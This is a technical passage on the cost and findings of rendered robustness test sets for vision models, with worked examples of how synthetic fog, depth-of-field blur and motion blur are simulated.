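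The ratio holds only within one renderer. McCormac and colleagues used photon mapping, in which the software first sends simulated photons out from the lamps and stores where they land, then looks up this stored light when it computes each image. Sixteen samples therefore leave less grain than they would in a plain path tracer, although the stored light is an approximation.

The number of light paths needed to render an image is the number of pixels times the number of samples per pixel. An Infinigen image has 1920 × 1080 pixels and uses 10,000 samples per pixel, so it requires about 21 billion paths. A SceneNet RGB-D image has 320 × 240 pixels and requires 1.2 million paths, or about 16 per pixel.

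Grain can also distort the result of a robustness test. Fog and focus blur both tend to increase $v$, because they add random choices to each light path. If a researcher renders the sharp kitchen and the blurred kitchen with the same number of samples, the blurred one may have more grain. A drop in the model's score would then reflect both the blur and the grain. To check, the researcher could re-render some of the blurred images with four times as many samples. If the score stays the same, the grain is probably not responsible for the drop.

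### What denoising changes

Denoising software estimates what a grainy image would look like with many more samples. CAD2Render, a toolkit that Moonen and colleagues built on the Unity game engine to make training images for factories, can use denoisers from NVIDIA and Intel. They report that a denoiser lets them use a tenth of the samples without noticeable grain or faults, making rendering a further ten times faster.

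Their own timings suggest a smaller gain for simple scenes. Fast rasterisation of 10,000 images took 2.3 hours at 1280 × 720 pixels and at most 3.6 hours at 3840 × 2160. Rendering nine times as many pixels took only about half as long again, so much of the time probably goes to work that does not depend on the number of pixels, such as placing objects and writing files. Path tracing at 1920 × 1080 took up to 4.8 seconds per image. If about 0.9 seconds of that is the same overhead, cutting the samples to a tenth would reduce the total to about 1.3 seconds before adding the denoiser's running time, which is closer to a fourfold speedup than a tenfold one. The overhead matters much less in a scene that takes minutes to trace.

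A denoiser also changes the kind of error in the image. Grain is random and averages out as the number of samples increases. A denoiser estimates what the image would look like without grain, and a wrong estimate can still look clean. It may smooth away the weave of a tea towel, a thin kettle cord or a faint shadow, because these are hard to distinguish from grain at low sample counts. A classifier that relies on texture could then fail because of the denoiser instead of the lighting or fog being tested.

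Denoising can also make tests of surface normals too easy. Many denoisers can use the renderer's own normals to keep edges sharp, so the corner of a cupboard may appear clearer than a camera would have recorded it.

Moonen and colleagues judged the denoised images by eye and say that the effect on machine-learning models needs further research. They were concerned with training data, where a small fault may matter little among thousands of varied images. In a test set, the same fault can recur in every image of one condition and bias comparisons between conditions. Before denoising a whole test set, a researcher could render a few dozen images with and without denoising and compare the model's scores.

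### Rendering times compared

The newest system in the comparison is SynthRender, an open-source tool built on Blender. *SynthRender and I-AsSET* (Araya-Martinez, Tom and colleagues, 2026) used it to make training images of industrial parts. The paper compared a computer with one fast consumer GPU to a rented machine with four older GPUs, and charted the time for rendering, labelling and training on each dataset. The rented machine mainly shortened the rendering time, because each GPU could render its own share of the images. The two machines differ in both the type and number of GPUs, so the comparison does not show whether renting is more efficient.

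| System | Date | Renderer | Resolution | Hardware | Time per image | Work outside that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SceneNet RGB-D, McCormac and colleagues | 2016 | Ray tracing with photon mapping, 16 samples | 320 × 240 | One GPU (GTX 1080) | About 3 s | Arranging the scenes |
| Hypersim, Roberts and colleagues | 2020 | V-Ray | 1024 × 768 | Rented CPUs | 26 vCPU-hours | Scene purchase, labelling |
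| CAD2Render, Moonen and colleagues | 2022 | Unity path tracing, 500 samples | 1920 × 1080 | One GPU (RTX 2070 Super) | 3.0 to 4.8 s | Modelling the parts and materials |
| CAD2Render, Moonen and colleagues | 2022 | Unity rasterisation | 1920 × 1080 | Same | 0.9 s | Same |
| *PUG* | 2023 | Unreal Engine | 512 × 512 | One GPU (V100) | About 1 s | Buying assets, building the environments |
| Infinigen, Raistrick and colleagues | 2023 | Cycles path tracing, 10,000 samples | 1920 × 1080 | Two CPUs and one GPU | 3.5 hours per pair | Writing the generators |
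| SynthRender, Araya-Martinez and colleagues | 2026 | Cycles | 1024 × 1024 | One RTX 4090, or four rented T4s | Charted per dataset | Modelling the parts |

The renderers can't be ranked by these times. Infinigen's 3.5 hours cover a pair of images for stereo vision and include generating the landscape, so the rendering alone takes less. At that speed, one machine would need twelve years to produce the 30,000 pairs that Raistrick and colleagues made for an experiment. CAD2Render's times come from its template scene, so they are a poor guide to how long a cluttered kitchen would take. Its two path-tracing figures differ because of DLSS, NVIDIA software that enlarges an image rendered at a lower resolution.

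The CAD2Render rows allow the fairest comparison between methods, since the scene and hardware are the same. Path tracing took roughly three to six times as long as rasterisation at this resolution, but produced better shadows and reflections. Unity offers a hybrid mode that adds limited ray tracing to rasterisation, but Moonen and colleagues found that it missed some reflections, shadows and highlights.

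Game engines have a much larger advantage over Hypersim. *PUG* divided its animal set among 64 GPUs and rendered more than 200,000 images in about an hour, so each image took about one second of GPU time. Even at the A100's rent of 4.10 dollars an hour, that costs about 0.11 cents. Hypersim's average image cost almost 600 times as much, or about 200 times as much per pixel, because it has three times as many pixels. *PUG*'s newer hardware, simpler scenes and more approximate lighting each account for part of the difference.

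### Fixed costs and the cost of another image

Some costs arise only once, however many images the researcher renders. One is the price of assets, which ranges from nothing to thousands of dollars. Raistrick and colleagues list $6,000 for Hypersim's scenes, $500 for the indoor dataset OpenRooms and $12 for Spring, a dataset built from Blender Foundation material. Infinigen needs no purchased assets, but its developers had to write 40,485 lines of code.

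Checking the scenes is another fixed cost. McCormac and colleagues furnished their rooms automatically and matched the category "box" to a collection of mostly mailboxes, so many mailboxes appeared in indoor scenes. Correcting such a mistake after rendering means repeating the work, which had taken them about a month on 4 to 12 GPUs.

Preparation can take more computing time than rendering. For *BEDLAM2.0* (2025), a dataset of moving synthetic people, the developers ran 10,592 simulations of how clothing falls and folds. These took about 8,600 hours on 12 processor cores, while rendering the training set took 467 hours on a single GPU. Rendering the same people again under different lighting doesn't require repeating the simulations.

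A second image of a scene often takes less time to render than the first. Araya-Martinez and colleagues rendered a whole sequence in one batch, so the software did not have to reload the objects and materials for every image. McCormac and colleagues computed the light once, stored it, and used it for all 300 images along a camera path. Reusing the light works if only the camera or the focus changes. If a lamp moves or fog enters the room, the software must compute the light again.

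A test that changes only the light or the focus can also reuse labels such as depth maps for every variant, which saves rendering time. Depth maps took 84 of the 467 rendering hours for *BEDLAM2.0*, or 18%. Infinigen saves less time when the camera moves, because it then has to rebuild its meshes.

The total can be written as

$$\text{total} = F + S\,(s + Vm)$$

where $F$ is the one-off cost of software and engineering, $S$ is the number of scenes, $s$ is the cost of buying and labelling one scene, $V$ is the number of images per scene and $m$ is the cost of one image. For Hypersim, a scene cost about 13 dollars to buy and 16 to label at the assumed wage, so $s$ is about 29 dollars.

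Two test sets of 10,000 images can therefore differ greatly in price. The table leaves out $F$ and compares Hypersim's 67 cents per image with the 0.11 cents estimated for a game engine.

| Cost per image | 10 scenes, 1,000 images each | 1,000 scenes, 10 images each |
|---|---|---|
| 67 cents | 290 + 6,700 = 6,990 dollars | 29,000 + 6,700 = 35,700 dollars |
| 0.11 cents | 290 + 11 = 301 dollars | 29,000 + 11 = 29,011 dollars |

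The set of many scenes costs about five times as much as the set of few scenes when images are expensive, and almost a hundred times as much when images are cheap, because nearly all the money then goes into scenes. Faster rendering therefore makes variants much cheaper but does little to reduce the cost of having many different scenes.

Automatic scene building can change this. *SimpleProc* takes 490 seconds on one processor core to generate a scene, which would cost less than half a cent at Hypersim's price per vCPU-hour. *Action-guided generation of 3D functionality segmentation data* uses a language model to help assemble its scenes and estimates the cost at 34 cents each. At these prices, making a thousand scenes instead of ten adds little to the total cost, and most of the fixed cost is in writing the generator. The scenes may be less convincing than an artist's.

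The cheaper set also gives less information about rooms in general. Suppose a model's average accuracy is 80%, and its accuracy varies between kitchens with a standard deviation $\tau$ of 10 percentage points. Within one kitchen, single answers are right or wrong, which gives a standard deviation $\omega$ of about 40 points. If the kitchens are a random sample, the typical error of the measured average is

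$$\sqrt{\frac{\tau^2}{S} + \frac{\omega^2}{SV}}$$

This is 3.2 points for 10 kitchens with 1,000 images each and 0.5 points for 1,000 kitchens with 10 images each. For a given budget, the error is smallest when

$$V = \frac{\omega}{\tau}\sqrt{\frac{s}{m}}$$

With these invented accuracies and the prices above, the best number of images per kitchen is about 26 when an image costs 67 cents and about 640 when it costs 0.11 cents. A researcher who only wants to know how fog affects one kitchen has no reason to pay for other kitchens.

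A robustness test that applies 20 corruptions at five severity levels, as 3D Common Corruptions does, needs 100 altered versions of each original picture. At Hypersim's average price, those versions would cost 67 dollars per original, and a million rendered images would cost 670,000 dollars and take 26 million vCPU-hours. Fog and focus blur would probably raise the cost, since they need more samples for the same amount of grain. A game engine that takes one second per image could render the million images in about 280 GPU-hours, for roughly 1,100 dollars at the A100's rental price, provided its approximations of fog and blur are good enough for the test.

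## What have rendered test sets found?

In the best-controlled rendered tests, an unusual viewpoint or surface material hurts the performance of most vision models far more than a change in the colour of the light. Some comparisons change more than one setting at a time, which makes the effects of each hard to separate.

### Familiar objects in strange poses

In early tests, researchers rotated a familiar object until a classifier no longer recognised it. Alcorn and colleagues did this in 2019 with 3D models of objects such as buses. *Evaluating the Robustness of Vision Foundation Models on an ImageNet Class-Subset* (Leinberger, 2026), a master's thesis at the University of Bamberg, reports that rotations made Inception-v3, a well-known classifier of the time, fail at a median rate of more than 80%. Lighting also changed the classifier's answers, and the sets of classes it most often gave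 for an object under different lighting had a median overlap of only 47%.

In 2021, Leclerc and colleagues released 3DB, a general framework for this kind of test. A researcher supplies the 3D objects and chooses what to vary, and the software renders the scenes and records the model's predictions.

### Eleven classifiers on PUG's ImageNet set

*PUG* describes the early pose studies as precisely controlled but lacking in realism. Its own ImageNet set of 88,328 images changes one factor at a time. The developers tested eleven models on it, and the table gives the accuracy of six in percent, averaged over all values of each factor. Yaw turns the camera left or right, and roll tilts the picture.

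| Model | ImageNet photographs | Camera yaw | Camera roll | Size | Texture | Background | Light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 81.5 | 38.1 | 26.9 | 35.7 | 27.0 | 29.5 | 13.6 |
| ViT-Large | 85.8 | 52.2 | 37.1 | 46.4 | 42.9 | 34.6 | 8.9 |
| ViT-Base | 84.3 | 37.5 | 31.7 | 33.0 | 28.5 | 26.6 | 4.1 |
| Swin | 83.6 | 56.0 | 41.8 | 52.9 | 40.1 | 42.0 | 19.1 |
| DINOv2 | 84.5 | 45.6 | 37.4 | 43.1 | 35.0 | 30.9 | 6.1 |
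| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 72.8 | 52.3 | 35.7 | 50.6 | 41.1 | 33.0 | 4.3 |

The models rank differently in the first column than in the others. ViT-Base slightly beats Swin on photographs but does worse on every factor, with a gap of 18.5 points for camera yaw. CLIP, which learned from captioned images, has the lowest ImageNet score in the table but one of the highest scores for yaw. *PUG* reports no statistically significant correlation between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy on the factors.

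With only eleven models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.60 to be significant at the usual 5% level. In the published accuracies, the correlation is 0.16 for camera yaw and 0.44 for backgrounds. The first is close to zero, but the second may be a real, moderate relationship that a larger group of models would confirm. ImageNet accuracy is a poor guide for choosing among these eleven models, but eleven are too few to show that the two kinds of accuracy are unrelated.

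The column for light has the lowest scores, but they don't show that coloured light is the hardest factor, because the developers varied the light only in the opera house. ResNet-50's 13.6% therefore reflects both the coloured lamps and the opera house. To separate them, a researcher would need to compare each colour with white light in the same opera house, but the published averages combine all seven lights. The rendered look of the images may also account for part of the drop from 81.5%.

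### Training on part of a grid

The developers also trained ResNet-50 on some combinations of factors from the full grid of animal images and tested it on the rest. Every trained network classified more than 99% of its training images correctly. A network trained on 50 of the 64 backgrounds reached 80% accuracy on the other 14. Training on only 30 backgrounds gave much lower accuracy on the remaining 34.

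More variety did not always help. Training the network on images of some of the animals on every background lowered its accuracy on the held-out images, possibly because the extra backgrounds appeared only with those animals. The network could then learn to associate, say, the museum with elephants. But training it on images of at least ten animals in every texture improved the results.

Photographs rarely let researchers test the effects of an object and its surroundings separately. Every image in NICO++, a set of real photographs grouped by surroundings, has its own background, so *PUG* argues that a researcher cannot tell whether the object or its surroundings caused a model's mistake.

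### Left, right and two captions

The vision-language models tested on PUG: SPAR, a set of 43,560 images, compare each image with several captions and choose the best match. If a model picks the wrong caption for an image of an elephant on the left and a camel on the right, it may have failed to recognize the elephant, the camel or their positions. PUG: SPAR separates these possibilities by making the scene more complex in steps.

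First, the model has to recognise one of ten empty backgrounds. The next step adds one animal from a list of 32, which gives 320 possible captions across the ten backgrounds. Adding the animal's position raises the number to 640. Two animals give 5,120 captions, or 10,240 with their positions. A final step gives the two animals different textures.

Most models recognised the backgrounds. Their results for single animals varied widely, and they did much worse with two animals. Part of that decline comes from the test's design, because a random guess is right 10% of the time with ten captions but only about 0.01% of the time with 10,240.

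A second test avoids this problem by offering just two captions, the correct one and a copy with one pair of words swapped, such as "left" and "right", so random guessing scores 50% at every step. The table shows the range of accuracies across ten models, in percent.

| Words swapped | One animal | Two animals |
|---|---|---|
| Left and right | 46.7–52.0 | 53.2–56.2 |
| Bottom and top | 50.5–66.9 | 51.2–60.3 |
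| Blue and red | – | 51.7–57.3 |
| Grass and stone | – | 49.9–57.3 |

The models did no better than chance at telling whether a single animal was on the left or the right. Many of them could name the animal, so the failure is in connecting its position to the words "left" and "right".

The developers also used rendered images to check ARO, a benchmark that tests whether models understand relations. Some of ARO's wrong captions are absurd, such as "the grass eating the horse", so a model can reject them without the image. After extra training on about 250,000 captioned rendered images, CLIP's average ARO score rose from 57.3% to 65.4%. Its score for left and right in PUG: SPAR barely changed, going from 49.8% to 50.8% with one animal and from 54.4% to 54.2% with two. The higher ARO score therefore did not mean that CLIP had learned to tell left from right.

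All ten models date from 2023 or earlier. Many current vision-language models write an answer instead of ranking captions, so these numbers do not indicate how those models would perform.

### Five factors from one baseline

For his thesis, Leinberger took three objects from each of 55 categories in ShapeNet, a library of 3D models, and rendered them with an extended version of Gutbier's Unreal Engine 5 plugin. The baseline for all comparisons shows the object from the front, in its original material, on a plain map, in natural light and without fog. Each of the other 20 conditions changes one of these settings. The 21 conditions have 160 scored images each, or 3,360 in total.

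A DINO model turns an image into a set of numbers called features. To score these models, Leinberger compared the features of each rendered image with those of ImageNet photographs, and a vote among the labels of the most similar photographs decided the class. ResNet-50 used its own classification layer. This table shows accuracy in percent for some of the conditions.

| Condition | DINOv2-L | DINOv3-L | ResNet-50 |
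|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 43.8 | 44.4 | 18.8 |
| Seen from behind | 28.1 | 31.3 | 11.3 |
| Seen from above | 18.1 | 21.9 | 1.9 |
| Wood | 41.9 | 41.3 | 6.3 |
| Camouflage | 34.4 | 27.5 | 3.1 |
| Glass | 22.5 | 21.3 | 3.1 |
| Living room | 38.8 | 37.5 | 7.5 |
| Red light | 45.0 | 41.3 | 10.0 |
| Dim light | 48.1 | 45.0 | 21.3 |
| Fog | 45.6 | 48.8 | 19.4 |

For DINOv2-L and ResNet-50, the view from above is the most damaging change, and for DINOv3-L it is about as damaging as glass. Confusion between similar classes, such as an office chair and a folding chair, does not explain the whole drop. When Leinberger accepted any class from the right ShapeNet category, DINOv2-L still fell from 59.7% to 25.5%. A likely reason is that training photographs seldom show objects from directly above. The ground also replaces the scenery behind the object, so the background may contribute to the drop.

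Changing an object's material to wood lowers DINOv2-L's score by about two points but reduces ResNet-50's from 18.8% to 6.3%, which suggests that ResNet-50 relies much more on an object's usual surface. The living room also lowers ResNet-50's score most. Coloured light makes little difference to DINOv2-L's score, which supports the suspicion that the opera house partly explains PUG's low scores for light.

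Fog seems to help all three models, but the evidence is weak. Out of 160 images, DINOv2-L got three more right in fog, DINOv3-L seven more and ResNet-50 one more. Because the same objects appear with and without fog, the uncertainty depends on how many answers changed. If fog corrects $b$ answers and spoils $c$ out of $n$, the change in accuracy and its typical error are approximately

$$\frac{b-c}{n} \pm \frac{\sqrt{b+c}}{n}$$

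If fog corrected nine of DINOv2-L's answers and spoiled six, the gain would be 1.9 points, with a typical error of 2.4. Leinberger points out that the small gain is consistent across models, but they were all tested on the same 160 scenes, so their agreement is not independent evidence. The view from above had a much clearer effect, reducing DINOv2-L's correct answers from 70 to 29.

A second set in the thesis shows how easily the effects of colour and texture can be confused. It renders each object from all five viewpoints with a uniform plastic surface in each of nine colours. DINOv2-L recognises 48.1% of the objects in their original materials and about 31% in plastic, but its accuracy varies by only 2.1 points across the nine colours. Leinberger concludes that colour hardly affects the strong models and that the loss of texture lowers accuracy by about 17 points.

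The first conclusion is sound, but the difference behind the second probably comes from viewpoint rather than texture. In the main set, DINOv2-L averages 32.6% over the same five viewpoints with the original materials, which is close to its result for plastic. The 48.1% therefore appears to be a front-view score, which was compared with an average that includes the difficult view from above. Another comparison in the thesis supports this reading, with front-view scores of 43.8% for the original materials and 45.2% for the colour set.

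### Depth from a single picture

Nugent, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Monocular Depth Estimation with Procedural Scene Perturbations*, built a test for depth estimators with Infinigen, which by then could also generate indoor scenes. They made 38 scenes containing a chair, desk, cabinet, fish or cactus, then altered these in 12 ways, with up to 60 settings for each, to produce 13,693 variations. None of the nine models they tested had trained on Infinigen images.

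Three of the changes involve only the camera, which can lean sideways (roll), turn left, right, up or down (pan and tilt), or move closer or farther away while zooming to keep the object about the same size in the picture (dolly zoom). Other changes alter the lights or materials, or move, turn, resize or bend the object. In one test, a cage of thin bars hides 10 to 40% of the object. The last change puts the object in an unlikely place, such as a chair underwater.

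The main measure is the average relative error, which is the difference between predicted and true depth divided by the true depth. Before calculating it, the software rescales and shifts each prediction to fit the object's true depth as closely as possible. The score therefore measures the object's shape but not its overall distance. A model that places a chair at 4 m instead of 2 m can still get a perfect score if the chair has the right proportions.

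Let $e_0$ be the error on the original scene and $e_1,\dots,e_N$ the errors on its altered versions. The average error and its instability are

$$\mu = \frac{1}{N+1}\sum_{i=0}^{N}e_i \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=0}^{N}(e_i-\mu)^2$$

The second number is high when a model is accurate on some versions of a scene and inaccurate on others. The results below are averages over the nine models, and lower numbers are better.

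| Change | Average error | Instability |
|---|---|---|
| Dolly zoom | 1.94 | 0.55 |
| Camera roll | 2.06 | 0.42 |
| Bending or reshaping the object | 1.68 | 0.40 |
| New materials throughout the scene | 1.71 | 0.37 |
| Bars in front of the object | 1.97 | 0.35 |
| Camera pan and tilt | 1.72 | 0.35 |
| Turning the object | 1.74 | 0.31 |
| Lighting | 1.72 | 0.18 |
| Resizing the object | 1.72 | 0.18 |

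The average errors are close together, so a conventional accuracy score would show little difference. Reshaping the object has the lowest error in the table but one of the highest instabilities. Finding this instability requires several versions of the same scene, which ordinary photographs do not provide.

Nugent and colleagues were surprised that camera roll caused such large errors in predicted depth. A roll only rotates the picture, so the correct depth map rotates with it and the model gets no new information about the object. Yet Depth Pro, the model with the lowest error overall, sometimes badly distorted the object's shape. For one tilted fish, it predicted that the middle of the body was closest to the camera, when the head was actually closest. PUG's classifiers also did worse with camera roll than with yaw, which suggests that both kinds of model depend on upright pictures.

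Depth Pro had the lowest average error, at 1.24 compared with 1.40 for UniDepthV2, but UniDepthV2 had the lowest instability. An example from a separate set of deliberately odd objects helps to explain the difference. When the researchers added a bump to a desk, Depth Pro detected it but got its size wrong, while UniDepthV2 predicted a flat surface. A model that tends to predict the usual shape of a desk gives stable answers but can miss unusual features that are really there.

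The researchers also measured how far a prediction moves from the model's own prediction for the original scene, without using the true depth. If $x_0$ is the original prediction, $x_i$ the prediction for version $i$ and $\Delta$ the relative difference between two depth maps, this self-inconsistency is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Delta(x_i,x_0)^2$$

This test is meaningful only if the correct answer stays the same, apart from a simple rotation or rescaling. For the five models that allowed this comparison, the scores were 2.42 for camera roll, 2.04 for new materials throughout the scene and 1.44 for lighting. A model whose error stays the same size can still fail this test if it is wrong in a different way each time.

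The nearly 14,000 variations come from only 38 scenes, so they show more about the effect of each change than about the variety of real rooms. The researchers also made only one type of change at a time, so their results can't show how changes interact, such as when the camera is tilted and a chair is partly hidden.

### Motion and stereo in bad weather

The other large test of 2025, *RobustSpring* (Oei, Schmalfuss and colleagues, 2025), added 20 corruptions to 2,000 already rendered frames from Spring, a set of stereo videos. It covered nine models that estimate optical flow (the movement of every point in the picture from one frame to the next), six that estimate depth from two cameras, and two that estimate motion in three dimensions.

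Oei and colleagues added snow, rain and fog to the existing images instead of rendering the scenes again. They placed the weather according to the scene's depth, so that both cameras show the same weather from slightly different positions. Spring's developers withhold the exact depth of the test frames to prevent cheating, so Oei and colleagues estimated it from the stereo pairs, which makes the placement of the weather approximate.

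Each corruption has one severity level, because more would have produced too much data for most users. The team adjusted each corruption until the altered frame reached a target structural similarity to the original. Structural similarity is a score of how alike two images look, where 1 means identical. The target was about 0.7 for most corruptions and 0.2 for noise.

The robustness score compares a model's output on the clean frame $I$ with its output on the corrupted frame $I^c$:

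$$R = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{i\in\Omega}\left\|f_i(I)-f_i(I^c)\right\|$$

Here $\Omega$ is the set of pixels and $f_i$ is the predicted movement at pixel $i$. A low score means stable predictions, whether or not they are correct. A model that always gave the same answer would score zero, so the benchmark reports accuracy separately.

Averaged over the nine optical-flow models, rain shifted the predictions by 28 pixels and snow by 14, while changes in brightness and defocus blur shifted them by less than one pixel. All four corruptions had similar targets for structural similarity, so their visible strength does not explain the difference. Rain and snow may have a larger effect because raindrops and snowflakes move, while blur leaves the motion in the scene unchanged.

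Rain disturbed the predictions for the scene around it as well as for the pixels it changed. Oei and colleagues tested this by leaving the changed pixels out of the score, since a model that tracks the raindrops is arguably doing its job. Even when they excluded about 90% of the image, the scores changed by at most 5%.

The models differed greatly. Rain shifted GMFlow's predictions by 8.6 pixels and FlowNet2's by 63.7, although FlowNet2 was the most resistant to noise. GMFlow ranks second by the average of its 20 results but fifth by the median, because it avoids extreme failures but is not especially stable under most corruptions. For stereo depth, noise and weather were among the most harmful corruptions. Someone choosing a model for a particular camera and climate will learn more from the separate results than from the overall ranking.

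Oei and colleagues worked on finished frames, so they left out coloured and moving lights, which would have required new renderings.

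## How do cheaper corruption methods work, and how much do they save?

Flat filters blur or fog near and far objects alike, but researchers still use them. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) applies four of them, including this one for fog:

$$I' = (1-\alpha)\,I + 255\,\alpha\,M$$

Here $I$ is the clean pixel value on a scale from 0 to 255, $M$ is a random cloud pattern between 0 and 1, and $\alpha$ is the fog's opacity, drawn between 0.4 and 0.8 for each image. At an opacity of 0.6, a car 5 m away and a lorry 100 m away both keep about 40% of their contrast. Real fog thick enough to reduce the car's contrast this much would make the lorry invisible. The filter also darkens the picture where $M$ is close to zero, whereas daylight fog brightens all but the palest surfaces.

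The fog in ImageNet-C has a similar flaw. Hendrycks and Dietterich generated a separate fog pattern for each photograph with the diamond-square algorithm, a standard way of making cloudlike patterns. The fog varies across the picture, but the variation is unrelated to the scene.

### What each corruption needs

Software needs information about a scene's shape to make corruptions fit it. The 20 corruptions in 3D Common Corruptions (3DCC) vary in how much of this information they need.

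| Input | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Image only (3) | Low-light noise, sensor noise at high ISO settings, reduced colour depth |
| Image and depth map (8) | Near focus, far focus, motion blur from sideways or forward movement, fog, three video faults |
| 3D mesh (9) | Flash, shadow, several lamps, field of view, camera roll, camera pitch, view jitter, occlusion, object scale |

Simulating noise doesn't require a depth map because noise arises in the camera's sensor, after the lens has formed the picture. For low-light noise, Kar and colleagues darken the image and add two kinds of random error. One imitates the uneven arrival of light and depends on the pixel's brightness, while the other imitates noise from the camera's electronics.

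In RobustSpring, Oei and colleagues group blur with noise and write that neither benefits from 3D rendering. This is reasonable for noise but hard to accept for blur from an out-of-focus lens, because the amount of blur depends directly on distance.

### Fog

Kar and colleagues use the standard optical model of fog:

$$I(x) = R(x)\,t(x) + A\,\big(1 - t(x)\big), \qquad t(x) = e^{-\beta d(x)}$$

$R$ is the clean image at pixel $x$, $I$ is the foggy image, $A$ is the brightness of the fog, and $d$ is the distance to the surface. The transmission $t$ is the share of the surface's light that reaches the camera. The attenuation coefficient $\beta$ sets how dense the fog is. Each metre of fog removes the same fraction of the light that enters it, so the transmission falls exponentially with distance.

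Suppose a grey surface has a brightness of 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, the fog has a brightness of 0.9, and $\beta$ is 0.1 per metre. At 5 m, the transmission is $e^{-0.5} \approx 0.61$, and the surface appears at

$$0.4 \times 0.61 + 0.9 \times 0.39 \approx 0.60$$

At 20 m, the transmission is 0.14 and the same surface appears at about 0.83, nearly the colour of the fog. A black surface beside it would appear at 0.78. The two surfaces differ by 0.4 in clear air, 0.24 behind 5 m of fog and 0.05 behind 20 m.

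*Model Adaptation with Synthetic and Real Data for Semantic Dense Foggy Scene Understanding* (2018) gives the visibility in such fog as $2.996/\beta$, or about 30 m in this example. At that distance, 5% of the contrast remains. Meteorologists call it fog when visibility is below 1 km, which means a $\beta$ of at least 0.003 per metre.

The flat filter uses the same equation, but with a constant transmission of $1-\alpha$ and a random cloud in place of the uniform fog. With $\beta$ at 0.1, opacities from 0.4 to 0.8 match surfaces between 5 and 16 m away. The filter therefore treats everything in the street as if it were at one such distance. This matters especially for depth estimators, which could use the way real haze thickens with distance as a clue to depth. The flat filter removes that clue, so it may be harder for them than real fog as well as less realistic.

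Depth-based fog is older than 3DCC. *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data* (2017) added it to Cityscapes, a collection of labelled street photographs, to make Foggy Cityscapes. Foggy Cityscapes has five versions, each with a constant $\beta$, and the original labels remain valid in all of them.

The result depends on the accuracy of the depth map. If a pixel on the edge of a road sign 5 m away mistakenly has the depth of a wall 20 m away, the formula gives it a brightness of 0.83 instead of 0.60, and the sign gets a pale fringe. The depth maps for Cityscapes are noisy and have gaps. *Model Adaptation with Synthetic and Real Data for Semantic Dense Foggy Scene Understanding* repairs them, using the outlines of labelled objects to keep the depths of neighbouring objects separate. *Semantic Understanding of Foggy Scenes with Purely Synthetic Data* (2019) avoids the problem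 by adding fog to Synscapes, a set of rendered street images with complete depth. In a comparison by eye, its fog looks far more realistic than that of Foggy Cityscapes, but this approach relies on images that someone has already paid to render.

A smaller error arises if the depth map stores distance along the viewing axis, because fog dims light over the straight-line distance to the camera. At the edge of a 60-degree view, a point with a stored depth of 20 m is 23 m from the camera, so its transmission should be 0.10 instead of 0.14.

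Fog with a correct gradient can also appear where real fog is unlikely. The main test set that Kar and colleagues released includes fog among its corruptions, but its images come from Taskonomy, a large collection of indoor scenes with full 3D information. *RoboDepth* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for depth estimators, leaves fog, frost and snow out of its indoor test because they rarely occur indoors. Steam or smoke can fill a kitchen, but it seldom spreads evenly.

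### Depth of field

To blur the kettle and keep the window sharp, Kar and colleagues cut the picture into layers by depth. They choose a near or far region to keep in focus and blur every other layer according to its distance from that region. They then put the layers back together. Starting with the farthest layer, the software updates the picture $C$ with each blurred layer $L_k$ in turn:

$$C \leftarrow a_k L_k + (1-a_k)\,C$$

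The opacity $a_k$ is 1 inside the layer and falls to 0 across its blurred edge, so the wall shows faintly through the kettle's rim.

A lens turns a point that is out of focus into a small disc on the sensor. Imatest, which makes software for testing image quality, calls this disc the blur circle. For a simple thin lens, its diameter is

$$c = D\,\frac{|d-s|}{d}\,\frac{f}{s-f}$$

where $D$ is the width of the lens opening, $f$ the focal length, $s$ the distance in focus and $d$ the distance to the object.

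Suppose a photographer focuses a 50 mm lens with a 25 mm opening on the kitchen window, 4 m away. The kettle is 1 m away, so its blur circle measures

$$25 \times \frac{3}{1} \times \frac{50}{3950} \approx 0.95 \text{ mm}$$

On a sensor 36 mm wide, the kettle's blur circle is about 6 pixels wide in a picture 224 pixels wide. The blur circle of a tree outside, 20 m from the camera, is 1.6 pixels wide, and even that of the most distant hill would not exceed 2 pixels. Objects in front of the plane of focus can therefore become much more blurred than objects behind it. A flat filter 6 pixels wide would suit the kettle, but it would blur the tree far too much and would also blur the window.

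The camera also determines how much blur is plausible. A phone camera focused on the same window would blur the kettle by less than half a pixel if it had a 6 mm focal length, a 3 mm opening and a sensor 8 mm wide.

Kar and colleagues write that they compute the blur with a pinhole camera model. A true pinhole keeps everything sharp, so the calculation must also assume an opening of some width.

The layers cause errors on surfaces that span several of them. The blur on a counter top that runs from the kettle to the window, for example, may change in visible steps. More layers make the steps smaller but take longer to process. The method also has no image of the wall directly behind the kettle, so it has the same problem at blurred edges as a filter on a rasterised image.

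### Motion blur

A moving camera blurs near objects more than distant ones, just as a fence beside a railway rushes past while the hills barely move. To reproduce this, Kar and colleagues turn the picture into a point cloud, a set of coloured points in space. If $u$ and $v$ give a pixel's position relative to the centre of the image, $F$ is the focal length in pixels and $d$ is the distance along the viewing axis, the pixel's point lies at

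$$(X, Y, Z) = \left(\frac{u\,d}{F},\; \frac{v\,d}{F},\; d\right)$$

The software then moves a virtual camera along a short path, makes a picture from each position and combines the pictures. When the camera moves sideways by a distance $m$, a point shifts in the picture by

$$\frac{F\,m}{d}$$

With a focal length of 200 pixels and a movement of 5 cm, the kettle at 1 m leaves a 10-pixel smear and the window at 4 m leaves a 2.5-pixel smear. The flat filter in *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* instead smears everything in an image horizontally by the same amount, between 15 and 34 pixels.

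When the camera moves forward, points in the image spread outwards from the centre. If it moves 5 cm towards the window, a point on the kettle 100 pixels from the centre moves about 5 pixels, while a point on the window frame at the same distance from the centre moves just over 1 pixel.

The virtual camera's movement soon exposes a strip of wall behind the kettle that the original picture doesn't contain. Kar and colleagues use an existing inpainting method to fill this hole with a plausible guess. More severe motion blur requires moving the camera further, so the image contains more invented wall and the guess is less reliable.

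Motion blur can also misalign the image with its labels. If the camera path starts at the original position and goes only left or right, the middle of the kettle's smear is 5 pixels from the kettle in the label. A test of surface normals would count part of that shift as model error. Centring the path on the original position avoids this.

Flat motion blur imitates a small camera turn quite well, because a camera that turns without changing position shifts near and far objects by the same amount at the centre of the picture. The depth map matters when the camera travels, as it does on a car or in the hand of someone walking.

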